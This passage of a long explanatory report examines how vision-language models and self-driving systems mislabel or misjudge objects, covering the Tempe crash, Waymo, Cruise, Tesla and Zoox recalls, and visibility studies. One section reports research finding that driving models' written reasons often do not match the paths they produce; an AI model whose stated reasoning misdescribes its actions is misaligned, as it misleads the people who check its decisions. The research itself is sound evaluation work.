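|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Chess, Go and other boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
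| Logos on cars and shoes | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Grids of dots or marks with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered (guessing gives 50%) | 50.9% |

In about 76% of cases, the answer would have been right for the familiar version. The two sets of results come from different pictures and models, so the higher average in 2026 doesn't show that VLMs have improved.

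Most of the tasks used pictures drawn by ordinary code, and models did badly on those too, so the failures can't all be due to oddities that image generators may have introduced in the other altered pictures. Some tasks were also hard for people, which is a better reason for caution. With a time limit, people scored between about 45% and 96%.

The models seem to register the relevant visual details even when they answer wrongly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features from VLMs' picture encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. This test needs access to a model's internals, so it presumably used open models rather than the five commercial ones. Gavrikov and colleagues similarly report that the models' internal activity partly contained the correct count, but that the models attended less to the relevant parts of the picture when they gave the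 usual number.

The error follows from the same arithmetic as the cow on sand. Suppose the visual evidence for a fifth leg is right 95% of the time, which gives odds of 19:1 in its favour, and that one dog in a million has five legs. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 50,000 to 1 that the dog has four. A model that has learned how the world usually looks will therefore predict four, and on random photographs it will nearly always be right. People presumably also expect four legs, but they look again and count.

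Attempts to make the models look again have had limited success. In Vo and colleagues' tests, asking them to double-check helped only marginally. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it. Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming added about 2 points, because it used them on only 30% of the questions. Within two families of open models, the larger versions tended to do worse than the smaller ones and gave the usual answer about 1.26 times as often. Briefer tests of GPT-5 and Grok-4 found similar failures.

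Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, and Vo and colleagues infer that the surroundings prompt the models to give the usual answer. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but the share of correct answers rose by only 21. The rest of the drop went to other wrong answers, so the models also have some trouble counting.

Researchers disagree about whether examples help. Before testing models, Vo and colleagues showed them several altered animals with correct counts, but found no benefit. Some models' responses even questioned the examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) reports that examples can help, using altered animals based on theirs. Gemini generated both the ordinary and the altered pictures for this study, which is a useful control because a model can't tell them apart by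 traces of the image generator.

### How the predictions have fared

The coverage view was right that variety produced CLIP's gains. Its further prediction, that growth alone would close the remaining gaps, did badly in the only direct test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on sets of 4 million to 57 million photographs, and compared each model with one trained on the same number of pictures that mixed photographs with renditions such as sketches. On most tests with renditions, the photograph-trained models were only about 40% as accurate as the others. That proportion was much the same at every size, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Commercial collections are far larger, so applying this result to them is an extrapolation, though the researchers see no sign that the pattern would change.

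Data can remove a shortcut, so the remainder view is too strong if it denies this. When Stojnić and colleagues assigned JPEG settings at random, so that the settings no longer correlated with any class, they could barely be predicted from the network's features. But this worked only because the researchers knew which association to break, and very few people would have thought to check the focal length of football photographs.

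The extra leg is a harder case because nearly all dogs do have four legs. An accurate dataset of any size would teach a model to expect four. Adding enough five-legged dogs to change the answer would make the model worse at guessing how many legs a partly hidden dog has. Changing the task the model is trained on looks more promising. VLMs trained specifically to count averaged 36% on Vo and colleagues' pictures, about twice the score of the five leading models, and gave the usual answer less than half as often.

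## How a driving system turns a wrong label into a wrong manoeuvre

A wrong label does harm only when something acts on it. In most self-driving cars, a chain of programs turns sensor data into steering and braking, and several of these programs use the label. Cameras record images, while lidar and radar measure distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses and radio waves. A detection program finds objects in this data, and a classifier labels them. A tracker links detections over time to establish each object's history and speed. A prediction program then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path and speed that avoid them all.

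| Step | What it produces | What can depend on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Position and size of each object | A camera-based detector may find only the classes it was trained on |
| Tracking | History and speed | A new label may start a new history |
| Prediction | Likely paths | Each class has its own typical behaviour |
| Planning | The car's path and speed | How much room to leave, who has priority, whether the object is worth avoiding |

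Even a correct label can lead to a bad manoeuvre if the rule attached to it is wrong. Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a car that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. It did so because the software had calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

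### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system (ADS), and a human operator sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

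The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road and could have stopped in about 2.1 seconds at full braking.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
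| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

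The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, and it needed those positions to work out how she was moving. The simplest prediction takes an object's current position $x_t$ and its position $x_{t-\delta}$ a moment $\delta$ earlier, and assumes that it will keep moving at the same speed for a further time $\Delta$:

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta} = x_t + \Delta\,\frac{x_t - x_{t-\delta}}{\delta}$$

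A driving system can't calculate an object's speed from only one position, and Uber's software usually assumed that a newly relabelled object would stay where it was. But a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, nearly the width of two lanes on that road.

Keeping the same label for a moment didn't help much, because the label was wrong. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. When it labelled the woman as either, it therefore predicted that she would move up the road beside the car, but she was walking across in front of it. It treated an object labelled "other" as motionless and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

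Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the software's expected pedestrian behaviours. The software could still have predicted her path from her observed movement, but only if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian.

The NTSB also links the system's failure to apply the pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk. This resembles the shortcut described in the first section, where a classifier uses the stripes of a zebra crossing to recognise pedestrians, but a hand-written rule could have the same effect.

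### A second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before the crash, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented the crash. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, and did not alert the operator.

Uber had added this delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over.

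When the second was up, the software calculated that even the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent the crash. It was not designed to brake hard in that case just to reduce the force of the impact, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had already slowed to 40.5 mph, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

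The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked afterwards.

### How much of the crash was due to the label

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It calculates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The contributing causes include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier.

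Because of the label, the software didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself and changed the labelling and the prediction together, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped.

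A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the crash, instead of suppressing braking, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph on impact. These limits, which Uber set for smooth driving, therefore left little chance of a good outcome once the software had recognised the danger so late.

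The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash despite the late warning, but Uber had designed its own system to switch that braking off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, in which its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but when a British research group tested a standard XC90 with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

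Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks, even though the woman was unfamiliar to its software. Its operators reported meeting such pedestrians routinely, its training covered them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber could therefore have prevented this failure by planning for it, even without better detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### Seeing an object and misjudging its motion

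When two Waymo cars struck a pickup being towed backwards in December 2023 (the first section's example), the known error was in predicting motion. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a lasting mismatch between the directions of the tow truck and the pickup. The wheels at the pickup's trailing end were turned, so it kept travelling at an angle across two lanes instead of swinging into line behind the truck, as a towed vehicle normally would.

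Waymo did not publish the path that its software predicted, but a common assumption shows how such an error can arise. Wheeled vehicles normally move along their own length. If a vehicle points at an angle $\theta$ to the road and travels at speed $v$, this assumption implies that after $t$ seconds it will have moved sideways by

$$y = v\,t\sin\theta$$

At 10 metres per second and an angle of 20 degrees, the predicted sideways movement is 3.4 metres in one second, about the width of a lane. The software would predict that the pickup will leave the car's lane almost at once, but the pickup would still be there.

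Both cars presumably made the same error because they used the same software. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the recall covered 444 vehicles, and all of them had the new software before Waymo filed the recall in February 2024.

A driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. Cruise explained the crash in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car's sensors at first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked their view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software wrongly calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at 10 mph, according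 to The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash*.

In this case, modelling the object in detail seems to have made the prediction worse. Software that treated the rear section as a plain box might have braked in time, because the box was slowing directly ahead. Cruise had introduced the fault in an update ten weeks earlier and corrected it within two days. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in a post quoted by The Robot Report that the crash required a rare combination of positions, speed and timing. He added that Cruise's cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind.

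### Measuring distance without naming the object

One way to reduce the effect of a wrong label is to give the car a simple check that doesn't use labels at all. Lidar measures the distance to a surface whether or not the software can name it, and radar measures distance and also how fast the object is approaching or receding. From these, the software can calculate the time to collision:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

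If the gap to a bus is 15 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second, the car has 3 seconds before it hits the bus. This calculation requires neither the vehicle's class nor any assumption about its front section, so it could have corrected the Cruise car's prediction. But it works best for objects already in the car's lane. In the Tempe crash, the woman was outside the car's path until about 1.5 seconds before impact, and the danger came from her sideways movement.

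Lidar and radar also have blind spots. A lidar scans in separate beams. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 17 centimetres at 50 metres, and a horizontal chain can fall into it. Radar measures speed only along the line between the car and the object, so someone crossing at a right angle produces almost the same reading as a signpost.

Waymo's cars, which have cameras, lidar and radar, have repeatedly hit chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected or responded to these objects, so it is unclear how many were due to the sensors.

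A car can also hit a solid object that it has detected if the software then dismisses it. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen when the perception software gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The score apparently estimates how harmful it would be to hit an object. A car needs some such estimate, because otherwise it would brake for leaves and plastic bags. But the score can be wrong, just as a label can, even when the software has detected the object correctly.

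### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion means combining the data from different sensors. It can make detection much more reliable, but the benefit depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 5% of clear scenes, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
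| One system alone | 1% | 5% |
| Brake if either system detects an obstacle | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Brake only if both detect it | 1.99% | 0.25% |

Braking when either the camera or the lidar detects something greatly reduces missed obstacles but nearly doubles false alarms. Braking only when both do has the opposite effect. In practice, their errors are rarely independent. Heavy rain, for example, interferes with both.

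Fusion can also lose information. Uber's software ranked some sensors above others and recent observations above older ones. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed.

### Marking space as filled

An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is filled, whatever fills it. A sofa, an overturned bus and a car of an unknown make would all appear as filled cells. Each new scan adds evidence. If filled and empty are equally likely at the start, a standard way to update the odds for cell $c$ after a scan $z_t$ is

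$$\text{odds}_t(c) = \text{odds}_{t-1}(c)\times\frac{P(c\text{ is filled}\mid z_t)}{P(c\text{ is empty}\mid z_t)}$$

If each scan gives odds of 4:1 that a cell is filled, three scans give 64:1, a probability of about 98%. As in the cow-and-camel example, multiplying the odds assumes that the errors are independent. If a reflection on a wet road causes an error in one scan, it will probably cause the same error in the next, and the map will show a very high probability for an object that isn't there.

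The basic map doesn't show where anything is going. In Tempe, it could have marked the woman's position as filled from the first lidar detection, but a planner that assumed cells never change would have treated her as stationary, as Uber's software did with objects it labelled "other". Newer versions therefore also estimate a velocity for each cell, which preserves an object's motion even if its label keeps changing. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a post both have zero velocity, though, so velocity alone doesn't show that the pedestrian intends to cross.

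Neural networks produce many newer occupancy maps, some from camera images alone. These networks learn from examples which image patterns correspond to filled space. They don't need a name for each object, but an unfamiliar-looking object can still lead to a wrong map. The road-anomaly collections described earlier, such as CODA and STU, contain suitable objects for testing this.

### Asking a person for help

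A car can also contact a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and answers a question, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. Waymo's assistants give advice while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. This works well when the car has stopped safely in front of something strange, because a person can often tell at a glance what has happened.

Remote assistance is too slow for an emergency like the one in Tempe, where the first detection came only 5.6 seconds before impact. It also depends on a working data connection and on the software detecting when it needs help. Uber's software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

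Asking for help whenever an object looks unfamiliar would overwhelm the staff. The detector in the earlier calculation raised a false alarm about once a minute, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would send about 1,000 requests a minute. If each took 30 seconds to answer, about 500 people would have to be on duty at all times.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the best-known company that relies on cameras alone. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its production cars have never used lidar for driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that cameras and a good enough neural network should be sufficient, because people drive with their eyes and a brain, and roads are built for people. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which to use when their readings conflict.

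Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, and millions of cars can collect far more unusual scenes than a few thousand expensive ones. This is an advantage if classifiers fail mainly because their training data lacks variety, as the coverage view in the previous section holds.

Critics usually reply that the comparison with people holds only if a network can interpret images as well as a human brain, which is the hardest part. A camera system has to infer distance largely from learned visual patterns, and it may get the distance wrong for the same unfamiliar objects that it mislabels. Lidar measures distance directly, so its errors have different causes. On this view, a disagreement between sensors is useful because it shows that one of them is wrong.

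The crash in Tempe gives some support to each side. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before. This favours having more sensors, at least at night, although the cameras were 2018 technology and the NTSB found that a person at the scene could see considerably more than one of the recordings showed. However, Uber's software lost the radar's speed estimate, which is an example of the problem Musk sees with conflicting sensors. The Waymo and Cruise cars that hit the pickup and the bus also had lidar and radar, but these did not prevent errors in predicting motion.

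The argument for adding sensors seems stronger for detecting obstacles than for predicting what they will do. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility is a more direct test of relying on cameras alone.

### One network from camera to path

End-to-end driving models replace much of the chain with a single network that turns sensor data into a path. Engineers usually train it on recordings of human driving. If $w_t$ is the car's recorded position at step $t$ and $\hat w_t$ is the position that the network predicts, a simple training loss is

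$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert \hat w_t - w_t\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The network doesn't have to assign an object to a class before avoiding it, and no hand-written rule can erase the object's history when a label changes. However, it still learns by association. If cars in the recordings nearly always brake when the car ahead shows its brake lights, the network may rely on the lights and respond badly to a stopped vehicle without them. And because it has no separate steps, engineers may find it harder to locate the cause of an error.

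Some of these models also use language. In 2024, Waymo researchers presented EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. It receives camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent movements, and writes the planned path as a list of coordinates in text. It can also list objects and explain its decision. The researchers acknowledged that it could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

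Nvidia's Alpamayo models use two networks. A VLM writes a sentence giving a manoeuvre and the reason for it, such as moving right because a stopped truck is blocking the left of the lane. The second network uses the VLM's output to generate the path. The hope is that general knowledge about the world will help such models with scenes missing from their driving data, and that the written reasons will let people check their decisions.

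### Whether the models look at the road

A VLM can answer many questions about driving without seeing the road. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called DriveBench and used it on 12 VLMs, most of them general-purpose. The models answered questions about driving scenes when given ordinary images, damaged images and completely black ones. The table shows accuracy on questions about how an object was moving. These questions had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%.

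| | Ordinary image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did just as well without the image. The questions specified the camera and the object's position in the picture, and a model can often guess the object's likely movement from these. In the driving dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, the car went straight ahead in about 79% of the questions about its own movement, so a model that always gave that answer would score well. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but some clues remained.

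The results also show why steady accuracy on damaged images can be misleading. People did much worse when the researchers added fog, darkness or other damage, while most models' accuracy barely changed. A model that makes little use of the image loses little accuracy when the image gets worse. When the researchers mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points in fog, and models more often gave the answer that they could not tell. The models seem able to detect a bad image but rarely report it unless prompted.

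These models are now old, and the larger Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT clearly did use the images. DriveBench is therefore better evidence about how to test VLMs than about how well today's models would drive.

### Whether the stated reason affects the path

Newer tests cover models that produce a path as well as text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) has Alpamayo-1.5 identify which visible objects are affecting its driving and which are irrelevant. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the text that four such models write affects the path.

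They kept the camera images the same, changed the model's written reasoning, and measured how far the path moved on average:

$$\text{displacement} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert w'_t - w_t\rVert$$

Here $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are the positions on the path before and after the change. A harmless rewording can move the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

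Changing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text, for example from left to right, moved its path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking out the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, about five times that difference. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with dots than when they changed its meaning.

In another test, the researchers used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The three models tested this way stopped mentioning the object, which suggests that they had been using the images. But the path did not always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to move right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its text gave a reason for moving left, but its path stayed almost the same.

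Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in each model's text with its unedited path. When Alpamayo-1.5's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, the text and path matched in 59 of 121 scenes. For AutoVLA, they matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another.

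This comparison may exaggerate the problem for Alpamayo. Many of its statements describe small moves within a lane, and a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right will still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, which could make its text and its path agree even if neither depends on the other. The test with rewritten text avoids both problems and also showed only a limited link between the reasoning and the path. All these tests used recorded scenes, so they don't show whether the resulting paths would have caused collisions.

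When the link between a model's text and its path is weak, a wrong word in the text is less likely to cause a wrong manoeuvre. Such a model might call an overturned school bus a snowplow and still steer around it. But for the same reason, a correct description of the bus would not be good evidence that the car would avoid it.

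## Driving into glare, smoke, floodwater and roadworks

A driving system can label every object around it correctly and still fail to recognise that it shouldn't be driving there. In a closed freeway lane, it may label each cone "cone" without recognising that the lane is closed. In dense fog, it may not mislabel anything, because the car ahead is never clear enough for it to label at all. Engineers call the roads, weather and other conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain (ODD). A car that leaves its ODD should slow down, stop or hand over to a person. To do that, its software has to sense the condition, determine that it is too difficult, and choose a safe response. Any of these steps can fail, and an observer outside the car often can't tell which one did.

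### A stop sign behind an ambulance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from NIST, the US standards agency, measured the first step for a single object, a stop sign. Self-driving cars often carry maps that mark permanent signs, but a map may not include a temporary sign at roadworks or one that folds out from a school bus, so the cameras have to find it.

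The researchers used a driving simulator called CARLA, in which a car approaches the sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h). Five object detectors process the images from its front camera. All five had learned from COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. The researchers calculated how far from the sign a car has to start reacting in order to stop in time:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

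Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins, and the second is the braking distance. With a reaction time of one second and a dry road ($f = 0.75$), the terms are 13.4 and 12.4 metres, about 26 metres in total. On a wet road ($f = 0.25$), the total is about 51 metres.

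Each detector gives a probability $p_m$ that it has found a stop sign, and values below 0.20 count as zero. The researchers tracked the average of the five and their standard deviation, which shows how much the detectors disagree:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}p_m,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}(p_m-\mu)^2}$$

To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and then stay at least that high. The researchers used the same distance in every test, including those in rain, where a real car would need about twice as much, so the test was lenient for wet roads.

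The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, which makes $3^5\times 4 = 972$ scenarios. A second set of 1,056 used harsher weather and more obstructions, such as trees, graffiti and a sign with altered colours and texture. Vassilev and colleagues report that many scenarios passed but give no overall failure rate. Instead, they describe eight failures in detail:

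| Scenario | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Rainy night, ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme rain, fog and low sun, tree | 0.70 | About 8 m |
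| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun ahead | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

At 30 mph, a car reaches a sign 12 metres ahead in 0.9 seconds. With a one-second reaction time, it would pass the sign before it began to brake.

The researchers conclude that fog and poor light do the most damage, but in these examples the obstruction seems to matter more. The ambulance delayed detection to 13.5 metres on a clear day, and adding night, rain and fog reduced that distance by only about 2 metres. The ambulance may have hidden so much of the sign that a person would also have been late to see it, but the study did not test people. Fog had a clearer effect on the altered sign, lowering confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02.

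The test with the sun ahead is weak evidence about glare. The listed setting puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, and confidence at the stopping distance was the same with and without the sun ahead.

Confidence also fluctuated as the car got closer. On the rainy night, it rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres and then dropped to 0.55 at about 14. A planner that used each reading on its own might start braking and then release the brakes. A tracker that remembers recent detections would reduce this problem, but the study tested only detectors.

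Disagreement between detectors is a possible warning sign. If two of five detectors output 0.9 and the other three output 0, the average is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which is large enough for software to detect. In most of the failures above, the detectors disagreed widely as the car approached.

But in one of two runs with a real car, the five detectors did not disagree. A person stood in front of a stop sign while a human driver approached it at 25 mph. All five detectors gave a confidence of about zero until the car was inside its stopping distance of 19 metres, and their average confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. The standard deviation stayed close to zero the whole time, as it would on a road with no stop sign. In the other run, at 10 mph, the detectors were confident from 28 metres to 12, but their confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and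 recovered at 7, just outside the stopping distance of 6 metres.

These results don't estimate how often a commercial car would miss a stop sign, because the detectors were general-purpose, they used a single camera, and CARLA's weather is simpler than real weather. But the 25 mph run does show why a driving system needs a separate way to tell when its view is poor. When a detector finds nothing, the system can't tell from that output alone whether the road is clear or the camera can't see it.

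### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Tesla has built such a check. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone, which critics dispute. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection" function, meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In effect, it is a detector for unfamiliar inputs that scores the whole scene.

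NHTSA began investigating this function in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In the most serious crash, a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian on 28 November 2023, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes.

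NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the check did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency writes that this happened in "each of these crashes", which probably refers to further crashes it found in Tesla's responses, since the fatal crash involved a pedestrian.

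A late warning is of little use at high speed. Vassilev and colleagues' formula gives a stopping distance of about 88 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h) on a dry road. A car at that speed covers this distance in three seconds, so the driver needs at least three seconds' warning to stop for a stationary car, even if they are already looking at the road and react within one second.

Fog and glare change large parts of an image, so they ought to be easier to detect than a rare object. It is harder to tell whether they are hiding anything important. Fog that hides a stopped lorry can produce much the same camera image as fog that hides only distant hills, because the lorry isn't visible.

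Tesla concluded that an update to the check might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told the agency that it could not identify such crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents.

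NHTSA then sent Tesla a letter dated 2 July 2026, with a reply due by 12 August. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the data needed to judge the check as a classifier. For two versions, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, the agency requests the number of training examples that show fog, glare and dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct and incorrect results. Those counts would show how often the check misses poor visibility and how often it raises a false alarm. As with rare objects, false warnings can outnumber real ones if poor visibility is uncommon. Drivers may then start ignoring the warnings, which gives engineers a reason to raise the threshold, even though the check will then miss more cases of poor visibility.

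NHTSA seems to suspect a trade-off of this kind. In its letter, the agency asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made FSD miss more real hazards. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone.

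The agency is also examining what drivers expect of FSD. It quotes a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether this matches how the system has performed in testing. A driver who believes the post has less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible.

Of the four cases in this section, this one has the strongest public evidence that perception failed, because NHTSA states that the system did not detect vehicles or poor visibility. However, an engineering analysis is still an investigation, and NHTSA has so far expressed concerns about the system without concluding that it has a defect. The alleged defect covers only the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the failure to detect the vehicle ahead.

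### Smoke at a fire

Smoke creates a similar problem for cars with no driver to warn. On 20 June 2026, a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into a smoke-covered fire scene. In July, Zoox issued a software recall because smoke may confuse its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

"Confused" could describe several failures. Smoke may have blocked the cameras' view, and the software may have treated the lack of detections as a clear road. Or the software may have detected the smoke but classified it as harmless, which would be correct for steam from a manhole. It may also have identified both the smoke and the fire engines but failed to recognize the combination as an emergency scene to stay out of.

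Lidar doesn't necessarily help. It can register smoke as a surface, because the particles reflect some of the laser light. Engineers can filter out these echoes so that the car doesn't brake for every exhaust plume, but a strong filter will make dense smoke look like empty space. Vassilev and colleagues mention that water droplets in heavy rain also interfere with lidar.

A better smoke classifier would fix only some of these failures. It would not help, for example, if the software already recognised the smoke but had no rule for fire scenes.

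### Slowing down for floodwater

In April 2026, a Waymo car drove into deep floodwater and was stranded. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May, Waymo explains that its cars drove into floodwater because, on higher-speed roads, they "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

By Waymo's account, the car detected the flood but failed in how it responded. Perhaps the software slows down instead of stopping on a fast road because a stationary car is a hazard there. Such a rule would suit a large puddle but be dangerous in a flood.

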